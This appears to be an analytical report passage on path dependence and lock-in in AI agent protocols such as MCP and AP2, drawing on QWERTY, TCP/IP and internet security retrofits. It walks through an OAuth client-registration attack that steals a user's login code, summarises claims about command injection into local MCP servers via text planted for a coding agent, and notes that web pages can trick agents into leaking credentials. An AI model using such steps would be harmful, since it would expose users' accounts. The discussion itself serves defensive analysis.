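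| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 31 |

The first adopter picks A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4, and every later adopter picks A too. If payoffs change only at every tenth adopter, a hundred adopters of A receive 1,450 in total, compared with the 1,750 they would have received from B.

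Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, lists the main simplifying assumptions behind these results: adopters cannot wait, they never switch, only past adoptions affect their payoff, and nobody owns or promotes either technology. He notes that future adoptions usually matter too when standards compete, so people may choose the standard they expect to win, and so make it win. He also notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption level off.

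### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard layout. According to the economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Christopher Sholes arrived at a similar layout while trying to stop his typewriter's metal arms from jamming. The gun maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had barely 5,000 machines with this layout, and during the decade other manufacturers found ways to avoid jams without it.

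Touch typing then became popular, and its first teachers taught it on Remington's keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout that offices had. A manufacturer could rearrange its keys cheaply, but a typist could not easily relearn them, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David attributes the lock-in to three conditions: the system's parts had to fit together, costs fell as more people used the same system, and investment in typing skills was hard to reverse.

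David also claimed that the market had settled on "the wrong system". August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard was inferior. The Navy study comparing it with the Dvorak keyboard used two dissimilar groups of typists and measured them differently. It took the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days, but averaged the QWERTY group's speed over the first four and last four days, which hid some of that group's improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most, too little to justify retraining typists.

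Puffert accepts that switching would not be worthwhile, though he cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing lessons. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) tested stories about the keyboard's origins with probability theory and electronic searches, and concluded that David and Arthur were right to call its history path dependent. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that early events can settle a standard for more than a century, though it does little to show that users lose much as a result.

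Laboratory evidence also supports the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. But participants in a laboratory don't have to discard years of training or installed equipment, so the experiment is a better test of network effects than of switching costs.

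### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), argue that writers often give evidence for a weak claim about path dependence and then draw conclusions from a strong one. They distinguish three degrees:

| Degree | What has happened | What it would mean for an agent protocol |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, but nothing better was available | MCP names its methods one way, and another way would have worked equally well |
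| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | A format proves unsuitable for a kind of agent that did not exist when engineers wrote it |
| Third | Someone knew of a better option that was feasible and worth its cost, but users did not get it | Engineers know how to carry a price limit to the airline, the benefits exceed the cost, and the protocol still omits it |

They accept that the first two degrees are common but doubt that the third often lasts, because a known improvement is an opportunity for profit. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned B could pay the first ten adopters slightly more than 6 each and the next ten slightly more than 3 each. These payments would total a little over 90 and start the adoption of a technology worth 300 more than its rival to a hundred users combined. The company could recover the money by charging later adopters.

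The claim that today's agent standards will last requires only first-degree path dependence, but the case for changing them now to protect human control depends on the third degree. This means that a better design must already be known, its benefits must exceed its costs, and the companies involved must be unlikely to adopt it unprompted.

A price limit that a bank can check plausibly meets the first two requirements, since AP2 already has one. Rules about when an agent should ask for approval do not, because nobody has shown how often an agent can ask before people stop reading the requests. If the industry settled on a poor approval rule in 2027, that would be second-degree path dependence. The best precaution would be to keep the protocol easy to change, and writing today's best guess at a rule into it could do harm.

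The profit argument is weakest for human control at the third requirement, because a company can earn money by offering a faster protocol but has little to gain from one that interrupts users more often. The three degrees also don't account for who gains and who loses, as Puffert points out. Suppose that a protocol without price limits saves developers a little more than it costs travellers. It is efficient by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, even though the travellers have less control over their money.

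### Why users may fail to move together

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked when the users of an old standard will switch to a better one. If all users know that the others also prefer the new standard, they all switch, because whoever goes first can rely on the rest to follow. But if users are unsure how much the others want to switch, they may all wait for someone else to start, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

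Suppose an assistant's developer and an airline both use an old protocol that is worth 5 to each of them. A new one would be worth 8 to each if both used it, but only 1 to a company that moved alone. If the developer thinks there is a probability *p* that the airline will follow, it should move only if

```
8p + 1(1 − p) > 5
p > 4/7, or about 57%
```

If each company thinks the other has an even chance of following, neither switches standards, even though both would gain if they switched together. In the terms of *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, this outcome is a Nash equilibrium (nobody gains by changing alone) but is not Pareto-efficient (a joint move would make some better off and nobody worse off).

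Farrell and Saloner found that talking to each other solves the problem if both companies want the new standard, but can make inertia worse if they disagree about it. In an article the following year, they described the opposite failure, in which new users rush to a new standard and leave existing users stranded.

Britain's coal wagons are a strong real example of lock-in. Into the mid-twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons, most of them owned by the mines and other customers. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until a large share of the wagons was replaced, and the law required them to carry the old ones or compensate their owners. The small wagons disappeared only after the state took over both the mines and the railways. This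 comes close to third-degree path dependence, but nobody has calculated whether the gain would have justified the cost of changing the ownership rules earlier.

### TCP/IP and FIPA

The internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, replaced an older protocol on the American military's research network on 1 January 1983. One authority funded the network and could set a date for everyone.

TCP/IP next had to compete with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete alternative that governments preferred. The ISO and the telephone standards body that is now part of the ITU developed OSI in the 1980s. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and the computer maker DEC all endorsed it. But OSI's committees wrote full specifications before working software existed, and had to satisfy so many interests that the result was very complex. TCP/IP's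 engineers required working implementations from the start, and universities already used them. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were organising their work by email that ran over TCP/IP. Mandates for OSI in the United States and Europe faded, although one of its offshoots, X.509, is still the format of web certificates.

TCP/IP's victory shows that official support for a rival standard may not be enough to overcome a lead in users. It does not show that users were stuck with the worse option, because TCP/IP also had simpler, proven software. The timing is useful for judging agent protocols, since TCP/IP became almost impossible to displace only after the World Wide Web brought in huge numbers of new users from 1993, ten years after the research network switched to it.

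An early standard can also fail without losing to a similar standard. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry group founded in 1996, wrote standards for communication between software agents. Each message began with a label for its purpose, such as `request`, `inform` or `refuse`. The traveller's agent could have requested a seat, and the airline's agent could have refused and given a reason. Both sides also needed a shared ontology, a formal vocabulary in which "fare" and "seat" each had one agreed meaning. FIPA completed its main specifications in 2002, and research groups built software for them, but companies never widely used them to connect their systems.

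Several causes probably limited the adoption of FIPA's standards. Few companies had agents that needed to communicate with unfamiliar agents, and agreeing on an ontology took work before anyone saw a benefit. FIPA's rules also required an agent that sent `inform` to believe what it said, and critics pointed out that no outsider could check what a program believed. Meanwhile, businesses connected their systems through ordinary web requests. Arthur's model excludes this outcome because its adopters must choose A or B, whereas real adopters can choose neither. A standard therefore has to be worth using before it has many users.

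### Where agent protocols stand

Agent protocols meet some of Arthur's and David's conditions for lock-in but not others:

| Condition | Tools (MCP) | Payments (AP2 and its rivals) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts must fit each other | Yes, assistants and servers need the same format | Yes, and banks and wallets have to fit too |
| Value rises with adoption | Yes | Yes |
| One standard has a clear lead | Yes | No |
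| An adopter can use only one | No | No |
| Choices are hard to reverse | Partly, since tens of thousands of servers exist | Hardly yet, since few complete deployments exist |
| Nobody promotes the technology | No, large companies do | No, large companies do |

MCP is closest to lock-in because competing AI companies support it and an assistant that could not use existing MCP servers would be at a disadvantage. Shared backing also helped VHS win the market for home video recorders. JVC licensed VHS to several competitors, while Sony started Betamax without major partners. IBM's ACP also fits the model, since it merged into A2A within five months of its release.

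Compatibility already seems to limit what MCP's maintainers can do. Bucknall and colleagues report that the first authorisation rules, from March 2025, relied on a way of registering client software that server developers often implemented badly. That November the maintainers moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback for existing software.

Other evidence suggests that agent protocols may be less prone to lock-in. MCP is less than two years old, and in July 2026 its maintainers removed the handshake that had opened every connection. Developers can also use several protocols at once, unlike Arthur's adopters. An airline can run an MCP server alongside its normal website, and a shop can accept both AP2 and OpenAI and Stripe's protocol. A new protocol can therefore spread before anyone abandons the leading one. Servers are also often short programs that AI tools help to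 write, so replacing them may cost far less than retraining typists.

If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which all back MCP, agreed on a replacement and built it into their assistants, most server developers would have to follow, much as the research network's users did in 1983. An airline or a hobbyist could not start such a change. MCP could therefore be locked in for nearly everyone who uses it, but not for the few companies able to coordinate a change.

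Bucknall and colleagues think it possible that MCP has already reached the point where updating everyone is a coordination problem, but they have not measured it. A large market share would not settle the question, because users may simply be satisfied. Better evidence would be:

1. Developers choose MCP for new projects although they consider another protocol better for their purpose, and they give compatibility as the reason. These are Arthur's S adopters after A has pulled ahead.
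2. Most servers still depend on old versions long after an incompatible revision. The share that has moved to the July 2026 version by mid-2028 would be a good test.
3. Most users want a particular change and say so publicly, but nobody is willing to go first.

Lock-in may also affect only part of a protocol. MCP's message format might be impractical to change when thousands of servers use it, but the protocol's maintainers could still add optional fields, such as one for the traveller's approval rule, without breaking those servers.

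## Adding a safeguard after a standard has spread

An optional field for the traveller's approval rule would protect her only once assistants and airlines used it. Retrofitting a standard means adding a property to it after it has been widely adopted. Bucknall and colleagues argue from the internet's history that any security gaps left in agent protocols now will become harder to close as the protocols spread.

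The internet's early engineers left security out because the network of the 1970s connected a small group of researchers who mostly trusted each other, and barriers would have hindered the sharing it existed for. In November 1988 a self-copying program written by a student, Robert Morris, disabled over 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Around the same time, Steve Bellovin published a list of flaws in the basic protocols. One flaw let a computer send messages under another computer's address, because nothing verified the sender.

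Similarly, MCP's first release did not require authentication, because developers mainly used it to connect an assistant to tools on their own machines.

### Four retrofits on the internet

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish practical obstacles from economic ones. Practical obstacles include installation costs, slower performance and the need to keep working with older software. An economic obstacle arises when a company could make the change but gains little unless others make it too, or when the insecure option is already in place and costs nothing.

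Web encryption is one example of a safeguard added after a standard had spread. Plain HTTP sends pages as readable text, so whoever runs a café's wifi can read or alter them. HTTPS encrypts the page and checks the site's certificate. The IETF published it in 2000, but for years mostly shops and banks used it, because the card industry required it for payments.

Their other examples are IPv6, the newer address system; DNSSEC, which adds signatures to domain name lookups; and RPKI, which protects the routes between networks. The adoption figures below are theirs:

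| Retrofit | Published | Adoption | Practical obstacle | Economic obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites still used HTTP by default in 2017 | Certificates cost money and were hard to install | A site lost little by staying unencrypted |
| IPv6 | 1998 | About 50% of internet users | It doesn't work directly with the old addresses, so networks have to run both | Early adopters pay while everyone still needs the old system |
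| DNSSEC | 2005 | Below 10% | A mistake can take a site offline | Signatures help only if others check them |
| RPKI | 2012 | About 50% coverage, reached recently | Networks risk rejecting valid routes | Protection depends on what other networks reject |

RPKI shows how the economic obstacle works. Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, and originally nobody verified these announcements. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube within Pakistan, announced YouTube's addresses to the rest of the world and made the site unreachable for much of it. With RPKI, the holder of the addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce them. The statement stops a false announcement only if other networks check it and reject announcements that conflict with it, so a holder that does the work of signing still depends on other companies for protection.

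DNSSEC has the same problem and a larger risk. When the messaging company Slack tried to turn it on in 2021, some users could not reach the service for most of a day. Adoption is much higher where someone pays for it. The Dutch domain registry gave sellers a discount on signed names, and more than half of Dutch domain names are now signed.

IPv6 is weaker evidence about safeguards, because engineers designed it mainly to provide more addresses. All four examples were also slow, but retrofits can go faster when a few companies handle most of the traffic. Google reported that the share of mail from other providers that reached Gmail over encrypted connections rose from 33% to 61% between December 2013 and October 2015.

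Three changes finally moved HTTPS:

- **Free certificates.** Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, opened in late 2015 with software that installs and renews certificates automatically. This removed most of the practical obstacle.
- **Browser warnings.** Chrome began to label unencrypted pages that asked for passwords "Not secure" in January 2017, and all unencrypted pages in July 2018. A site that did nothing now risked losing visitors.
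- **A government mandate.** The United States required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

The effects of the three changes overlap, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. Half of the popular sites still defaulted to HTTP in 2017, after the federal deadline and more than a year after free certificates arrived, which suggests that the warnings mattered a good deal. Chrome users now load more than nine in ten pages over HTTPS. The changes made encryption easier for sites to use or harder to ignore, without altering the protocol.

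### MCP's client registration

Before the traveller's assistant can ask for access to her airline account, the airline's authorisation server has to know which program is asking and where to send the one-time code. Developers traditionally registered their apps by hand, which does not work when an assistant may connect to any of thousands of servers. MCP's rules of March 2025 therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the assistant registers itself on the spot and receives an ID. An attacker can do the same:

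1. He registers a program with the airline and gives his own web address as the place to send codes.
2. He sends the traveller a link to the airline's real login page, with his program's ID in the link.
3. She logs in and approves.
4. The airline sends the code to the attacker, who trades it for a token and uses her account.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the weakness is. Of the 7,973 live remote servers it found, 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those offered dynamic registration. 119 servers remained after the researchers removed duplicates and those they could not test. Of these, 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in dynamic registration, and 114 accepted any address as the destination for the authorization code. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone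 else's.

The 96.6% figure leaves out 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise dynamic registration and 316 that the researchers had to exclude because of strict corporate access controls. Those 316 may be better defended than the servers tested.

Bucknall and colleagues present this finding as a reason for the change the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made in November 2025, but the study appeared in May 2026. The maintainers gave other reasons. In their proposal, MCP contributors called the new method a better default for clients and servers that have no prior relationship. Parecki, who helped write the rules, adds in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (2025) that he wanted something that would work for large companies as well as hobbyists.

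Under the new method, Client ID Metadata Documents, the assistant's ID is a web address where the assistant's developer publishes a file listing the program's name and the addresses that may receive codes. The airline fetches the file and sends codes only to those addresses. An attacker cannot add his address to that file, but he can publish a file on his own domain and give his program any name, so the airline should show the domain to the traveller or accept only domains it trusts. In the flow described in Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), checking the domain against a trust policy is optional.

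Dynamic registration remains as a fallback for authorisation servers that do not support the new files. The fallback lets honest assistants connect, but it also leaves the attack possible, because the attacker can contact the airline's registration address directly even if honest assistants no longer use it. The airline is safe from this attack only when it closes the address or restricts what people can register there.

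In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol's maintainers deprecated dynamic registration, meaning that new software should not use it and that they plan to remove it from the specification. The earliest they can remove it is July 2027. Servers that already accept registrations will continue to do so after the removal unless their owners change them.

### The dispute over local servers

Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer. The traveller might have one on her laptop that reads her calendar. To start it, the assistant takes a command from a settings file and passes it to the operating system, which runs whatever the command contains.

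In April 2026 OX Security, in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, called this a critical flaw in MCP's design. An attacker who can change the settings, for example through an exposed web form or text planted where a coding agent will read it, can run any program on the machine. OX, which sells security products, says it ran commands on six live services and placed a malicious test server in 9 of 11 MCP directories. It estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, but it demonstrated attacks on far fewer systems.

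OX wanted the official software kits to launch only commands on an approved list, or only servers with a published manifest, a file that declares what the server is and how to start it. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". In its view, the settings file is trusted, and a developer whose application lets strangers write to it has to clean their input. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes the related position that a malicious local server can already do anything the user can, because the user ran it. That reasoning fits servers the user chose better than it fits OX's cases, in which an outsider picks the program.

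Anthropic is right that the proposed fixes would leave gaps. One product on OX's list of vulnerable software allowed only approved commands, but attackers could get around this by adding arguments to one of them. A server with a manifest can also still be malicious. Bucknall and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that was harmless for 15 versions and then began copying users' emails to an outside address.

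OX has the better argument about defaults. Several products had the same weakness, and a stricter default in the shared kits would have protected developers who never considered the problem. A warning before the kit runs an unfamiliar command might have caught many of these cases with less disruption.

The strict fix, manifest-only launching, would have taken little work in November 2024, when only a few servers existed. Now it would stop every existing local server from starting until its author had published a manifest, and every application would have to enforce the rule. Nothing in the public exchange shows that Anthropic refused the fix for this reason.

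### From security to accountability

The security record applies only in part to audit trails and accountability hooks (fields or steps that tie an agent's action to an answerable person or organisation). The practical obstacles are much the same, but the economic one may be worse because an audit trail needs linked records from every company in the chain. Suppose the traveller's booking passes through the assistant, the agency and the airline, and each has an independent 50% chance of keeping records that link to the others. A complete trail would then exist for one booking in eight. At 90%, it would exist for about 73% of bookings.

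The larger difference is in who benefits from the safeguard. A bank that turns on HTTPS protects itself and its customers, while an operator that records how its assistant accepted a $460 fare creates evidence for a claim against itself. The operator therefore has a reason to resist keeping the record, beyond the usual reasons for delay. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that MCP's leaders could refuse a function that conflicts with their employers' interests, but do not claim that this has happened.

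There has recently been no resistance to adding safeguards to MCP, but not much progress either. The Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group, which anyone may join, includes in its scope tamper-evident records of what a tool call did and under what authority. The July revision deprecated MCP's own logging feature and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry. The deprecated feature carried diagnostic messages and was never an audit trail, so users lost little protection.

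Some of what worked for HTTPS should work here too. Free tools would make records cheaper to keep, but would not persuade an operator that prefers to have none. Browser warnings worked because a browser can see whether a page is encrypted, and because browser makers did not own most of the sites they warned about. A shop or bank can also check whether a request carries an agent's identity or a signed mandate. But nobody outside the operator can see whether its log is complete, and the company best placed to warn the traveller is often the one that runs her assistant.

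Of the methods that added safeguards to earlier standards, outside requirements are the most applicable to agents. The card industry got checkout pages encrypted long before most of the web was, and card networks could likewise require signed payment mandates. For approval steps and logs that mainly protect the user, the requirement will probably have to come from a law or a powerful buyer.

Adding a safeguard later also cannot recover records that were never kept. A site that adopts encryption late still protects its future visitors, but an operator that starts keeping proper records in 2030 cannot use them to settle a dispute from 2027.

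### How fast MCP has changed

MCP's record so far is the best argument that safeguards can be added after a standard has spread. Its maintainers introduced authorisation rules in March 2025 and revised them in June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. The June 2025 revision required servers to check that a token was meant for them. Under the July 2026 revision, an assistant may not reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another, and it must check which server sent an authorisation code whenever the reply names the server. That revision also dropped the opening handshake, even though MCP was by then in wide use.

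IPv6 took 28 years to reach half of internet users. Its adoption depends on thousands of network operators, many of which have equipment to replace, whereas a few companies maintain the main assistants and MCP's official development kits. The Agentic AI Foundation expected that most servers that only look things up would need modest updates for the July revision, but that servers that rely on sessions or long-running work would need a broader review.

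Bucknall and colleagues advise assuming that safeguards will be at least as hard to add to agent protocols as they were to add to the internet. This goes further than their evidence, since they acknowledge that they have not shown a security deficit in MCP, and MCP's rules have so far changed much faster than the internet's did.

Despite MCP's authorisation rules, 40.55% of the live servers in Zhou and colleagues' scan still let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of the ones the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations, so the figure overstates the danger, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. Its owner had not followed any of the authorisation rules, although all of them were available.

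The July release may also have been the last to change so much so abruptly. With it, the maintainers adopted a policy that guarantees at least twelve months between a feature's deprecation and its removal, a wait they did not apply to the old handshake. The Agentic AI Foundation says this gives businesses the predictability they need, and it probably does. But an unsafe feature will now also stay in the specification for at least a year after the maintainers deprecate it.

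## Whether adaptable AI agents weaken lock-in

Retrofits on the internet were slow partly because people had to do the work. Site owners installed certificates by hand, and network engineers ran two address systems side by side. If software can now do most of this, the history of HTTPS and IPv6 may be a poor guide to agent protocols. The argument runs as follows:

1. Users stay locked in to a standard because leaving it costs more than staying.
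2. AI systems can read a specification, write software that follows it and translate messages between standards.
3. These abilities greatly reduce the cost of leaving.
4. Today's agent standards will therefore bind people less than earlier standards did, and early mistakes in them matter less.

Marro and Torr (2025) make the best-developed case for the first three steps in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*. They argue that agents make it easy for any two digital services to exchange data, even if the owner of one objects, because an agent can operate a website built for people. Their argument concerns closed platforms such as social networks. Unlike these platforms, an agent standard has no single owner who profits from keeping users in, but its users face many of the same difficulties when they leave.

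Step 1 is close to a definition, and good evidence supports step 2. Step 3 depends on which costs an AI system can reduce.

### Four kinds of switching cost

Suppose the airline wants to move its booking service from MCP to a successor:

| Cost | What the airline has to do | How far AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting code | Replace its server and test the new one | A great deal |
| Coordinating with others | Wait until enough assistants support the successor | Partly, by translating for those that have not moved |
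| Rebuilding trust | Get others to accept its new keys, and decide whose signatures to accept | Hardly, because each party decides for itself |
| Legal and contractual ties | Renegotiate with its payment processor and repeat its security audits | It can draft documents, but people have to agree to them |

Many websites stayed unencrypted even after free certificates had removed most of the work of installing HTTPS, so easier installation was not enough to make them switch. The problem with British coal wagons was almost entirely one of coordination and law, and building wagons faster would not have solved it.

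### A tipping point

A simple model shows how these costs interact. Each firm uses either an old standard, worth *a* to it, or a new one, worth *b*. It also gains up to *n* from reaching the other firms, a share *x* of which has already switched to the new standard. Switching has a one-time cost of *c*. The quality of translation between the standards, *t*, ranges from 0, where firms on different standards cannot communicate, to 1, where they communicate as if they shared one.

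```
switch:  b + n[x + t(1 − x)] − c
stay:    a + n[(1 − x) + tx]
```

A firm that switches reaches the firms that have moved directly, and the rest through translation. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that switching pays when

```
(b − a − c) + n(1 − t)(2x − 1) > 0
```

and solving for *x* gives the tipping point:

```
x* = 1/2 + (a − b + c) / (2n(1 − t))
```

Once a larger share than *x\** has moved, every remaining firm gains by following. Arthur's model has a similar threshold, but his adopters never switch. With *a* = 10, *b* = 13 and *n* = 20, the results are:

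| Switching cost *c* | Translation *t* | Tipping point *x\** |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.75 |

With cheap rewriting alone, 45% of firms, down from 62.5%, would still have to move at a loss before the others followed. If translation is also good, the first firm breaks even by moving alone, so any further advantage would start the change.

In the last row, translation has the opposite effect. A tipping point above 1 means that a firm would not switch even if all the others had. The new standard is better by 3 but costs 8 to adopt, and translation lets the firm reach everyone without adopting it. Translation therefore speeds up a change only when the new standard's advantage exceeds the cost of switching. When the cost is higher, translation protects the old standard. In a related result from 1992, Farrell and Saloner found that converters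 between rival technologies can make the market outcome worse.

Trust and legal ties can decide which side of that line a firm is on. Suppose that 5 of the original cost of 8 was for code and 3 was for trust and contracts. If AI cuts the code cost to 0.5, the total is 3.5, which is still more than the new standard's advantage of 3. With *t* = 0.9, the tipping point is still 0.625.

These numbers are only illustrations, and the model treats all firms as identical and translation as free.

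### How cheap rewriting and translation have become

The idea that agents could agree on their own formats took shape in Agora, which Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*. Ordinary language can express almost anything, but a model has to process every message, which is expensive. A fixed format is cheap to process, but somebody has to write software for it. Agora moves from one to the other:

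1. Two agents start in ordinary language, and their models read and answer each message.
2. If the same kind of request keeps coming up, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of a format.
3. Each agent's model writes a small program, called a routine, that handles its side.
4. Later messages carry a hash of the document, the request itself and a list of places where the document can be downloaded. A receiver that doesn't know the document fetches it and checks the hash.
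5. If a routine fails, the agents return to ordinary language.

In the first demonstration, an agent for a tour company asked another agent for weather forecasts. An exchange in ordinary language cost about $0.020 on average. Negotiating a format and writing a routine for each agent to handle it cost $0.043, which paid for itself by the third request. The agents used different models from different companies, and the tour company's agent could take the document describing the format to another weather service if the first one closed.

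The second demonstration had 85 assistants and 15 service agents, which handled tasks such as hotel bookings, taxis and food orders. A thousand requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 when the agents used ordinary language. The agents shared their documents, and common formats for particular tasks spread without anybody choosing them.

Marro and colleagues ran all the agents themselves and told them where to find one another. No agent had a commercial reason to refuse a format, and no bank had to accept a payment. The results are therefore good evidence about the work that code and formats require, but little evidence about trust. Agora also still needs a common standard, though a smaller one. Its agents must all use the same outer message format, and it leaves the most frequent traffic to conventional standards with human-written software.

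*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that agents can reuse a protocol document without a central authority, even if they have never interacted. The document's hash proves only that it is the one the sender named. A dishonest shop could write a format with no field for a spending limit, and its hash would still be valid.

The Agent Network Protocol has a similar negotiation step. According to *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025), one agent proposes a protocol, both generate code for it, and they test the code together on agreed data. The white paper acknowledges that this takes time and depends on how well AI can write code, so agents should save the results for reuse. It leaves open how to reward agents for publishing their formats and settling on common ones, a coordination problem that standards committees have long faced.

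AI has quickly become better at using other people's software since then. Marro and Torr report that the best score on WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on copies of ordinary websites, rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026. People score 78.24%. An assistant can therefore often use an airline's website even if the airline supports no agent protocol.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of AI agents rewriting software. Bun is a popular program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator had AI agents translate 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of a Claude model worked in parallel, and separate copies checked each change for mistakes. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.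 Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. He writes that until very recently, the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like this.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source. Prisma, which hosts applications on Bun, provides some outside support. It found that the Rust version handled the memory leaks and connection failures it had met in the old one, and launched its service on the Rust version.

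At the price per line of Bun's Rust rewrite, about $0.31, rewriting an MCP server of 1,000 lines would cost roughly $300. That estimate is optimistic for smaller projects, because Bun had unusually good tests and many small servers have few or none. Bun's team had written its tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the old and new versions. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that other teams would need an engineer who knows the code well, a very strong test suite and a willingness to spend on AI without knowing how well it will work.

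Other companies have reported similar savings on simpler work. Airbnb said in 2025 that AI helped it convert nearly 3,500 test files to a different testing tool in six weeks, compared with an estimated year and a half by hand.

These projects are limited evidence about standards because neither company needed anyone else to change. Bun's team changed the program's internals and tried to preserve its behaviour so that programs built on Bun would keep working. Airbnb's test files mattered only to Airbnb. A new version of MCP changes the part that other companies depend on, and making code easier to write does not give those companies a reason to accept the new version.

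Anyone can already copy MCP's published specification for free and develop it differently. But Bucknall and colleagues think direct competition with MCP is probably infeasible, because many companies that might back a rival already support it through the AAIF.

### What translation cannot carry

Suppose the traveller has signed a mandate in AP2's format, and a shop accepts only OpenAI and Stripe's protocol. A translating agent can copy her $120 limit into the right field of the other format, but it cannot carry over her signature, which is valid only for the exact text she signed.

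The agent could attach the original mandate, but this helps only if the shop's payment provider can check AP2 mandates. Otherwise the agent has to sign the new version with its own key, and the provider has to decide whether to trust the agent. The new version still includes the limit, but the provider has only the agent's word that the traveller approved it.

Converting between message formats also cannot make a shop accept a payment. Acceptance depends on contracts between the shop, its processor and a card network, which determine who bears a loss. This is why Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are negotiating a shared framework for recognising agents, although software could already convert between their formats.

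The law can also bar agents from access that is technically possible. Marro and Torr note that many websites prohibit automated access in their terms of service, and that courts have not settled how far these terms are binding. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site through customers' accounts. Some websites also use technical defenses, such as a Cloudflare tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of useless content.

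A translator that both sides trust is an attractive target for attackers. Blockchain bridges, which hold money on one blockchain to back a matching amount on another, are an extreme example. In March 2022 attackers obtained five of the nine keys that protected the Ronin bridge and took around $600 million. An agent that connects two payment protocols might hold no money, but it would need credentials for both sides, and Marro and Torr warn that a malicious web page can trick an agent into disclosing credentials.

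Translation errors are less dramatic and probably more common. According to Marro and Torr, models sometimes invent a match between two fields or leave out an important one, and the data is then wrong without any error message. Even with close checking, Bun's port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known faults, since repaired, most of them from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a check that also did necessary work disappeared from the finished program because Rust, unlike Zig, drops that kind of check from released versions. Bun had more than a million automatic checks to catch such mistakes, while two companies that translate each other's booking requests have no shared test for whether "under $400" includes the baggage fee.

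A limit is most at risk when the other format has no place for it. If the assistant's request includes a maximum price and the agency's format has no field for one, the translator must either stop or send a request that looks valid but lacks the limit. Even if each translation preserves the limit 99% of the time, about 300 of every 10,000 bookings that pass through three translations would arrive without it.

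Flexible agents also give attackers more options. Bucknall and colleagues observe that support for old versions of a protocol can open new ways to attack it. Similarly, a dishonest shop could claim to support only a format without signed mandates, and an assistant that can use any format might accept that. A less adaptable assistant that could use only formats with signed mandates would protect the traveller because it could not complete the purchase.

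In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) expect agents to rely more on protocols. Their review of research on agents argues that exchanges with tools and other agents remain fragile when a model has to improvise them, and that a fixed, machine-readable specification makes the model's task easier. The argument is conceptual, but it fits Agora's results. Agents in the demonstrations could choose how to communicate, and they moved from free conversation to fixed formats because those were cheaper.

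### Models may prefer what they already know

Language models learn to program from existing code, so they may steer developers toward established technology. Twist and colleagues found in 2025 that eight models used Python for 90% to 97% of benchmark problems that any language could solve. When asked to start new projects for which Python was a poor fit, the models still chose it 58% of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

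The same could happen with agent protocols, though that study did not cover them. If the airline's developer asks a coding assistant to make the booking service available to agents without naming a protocol, the assistant will probably suggest MCP, because most of the examples in its training data use MCP. The new server then becomes another example for the next generation of models. Since Stein found signs of AI help in most new MCP servers, this feedback loop could be strong. It would act as a network effect that doesn't depend on users communicating with each other.

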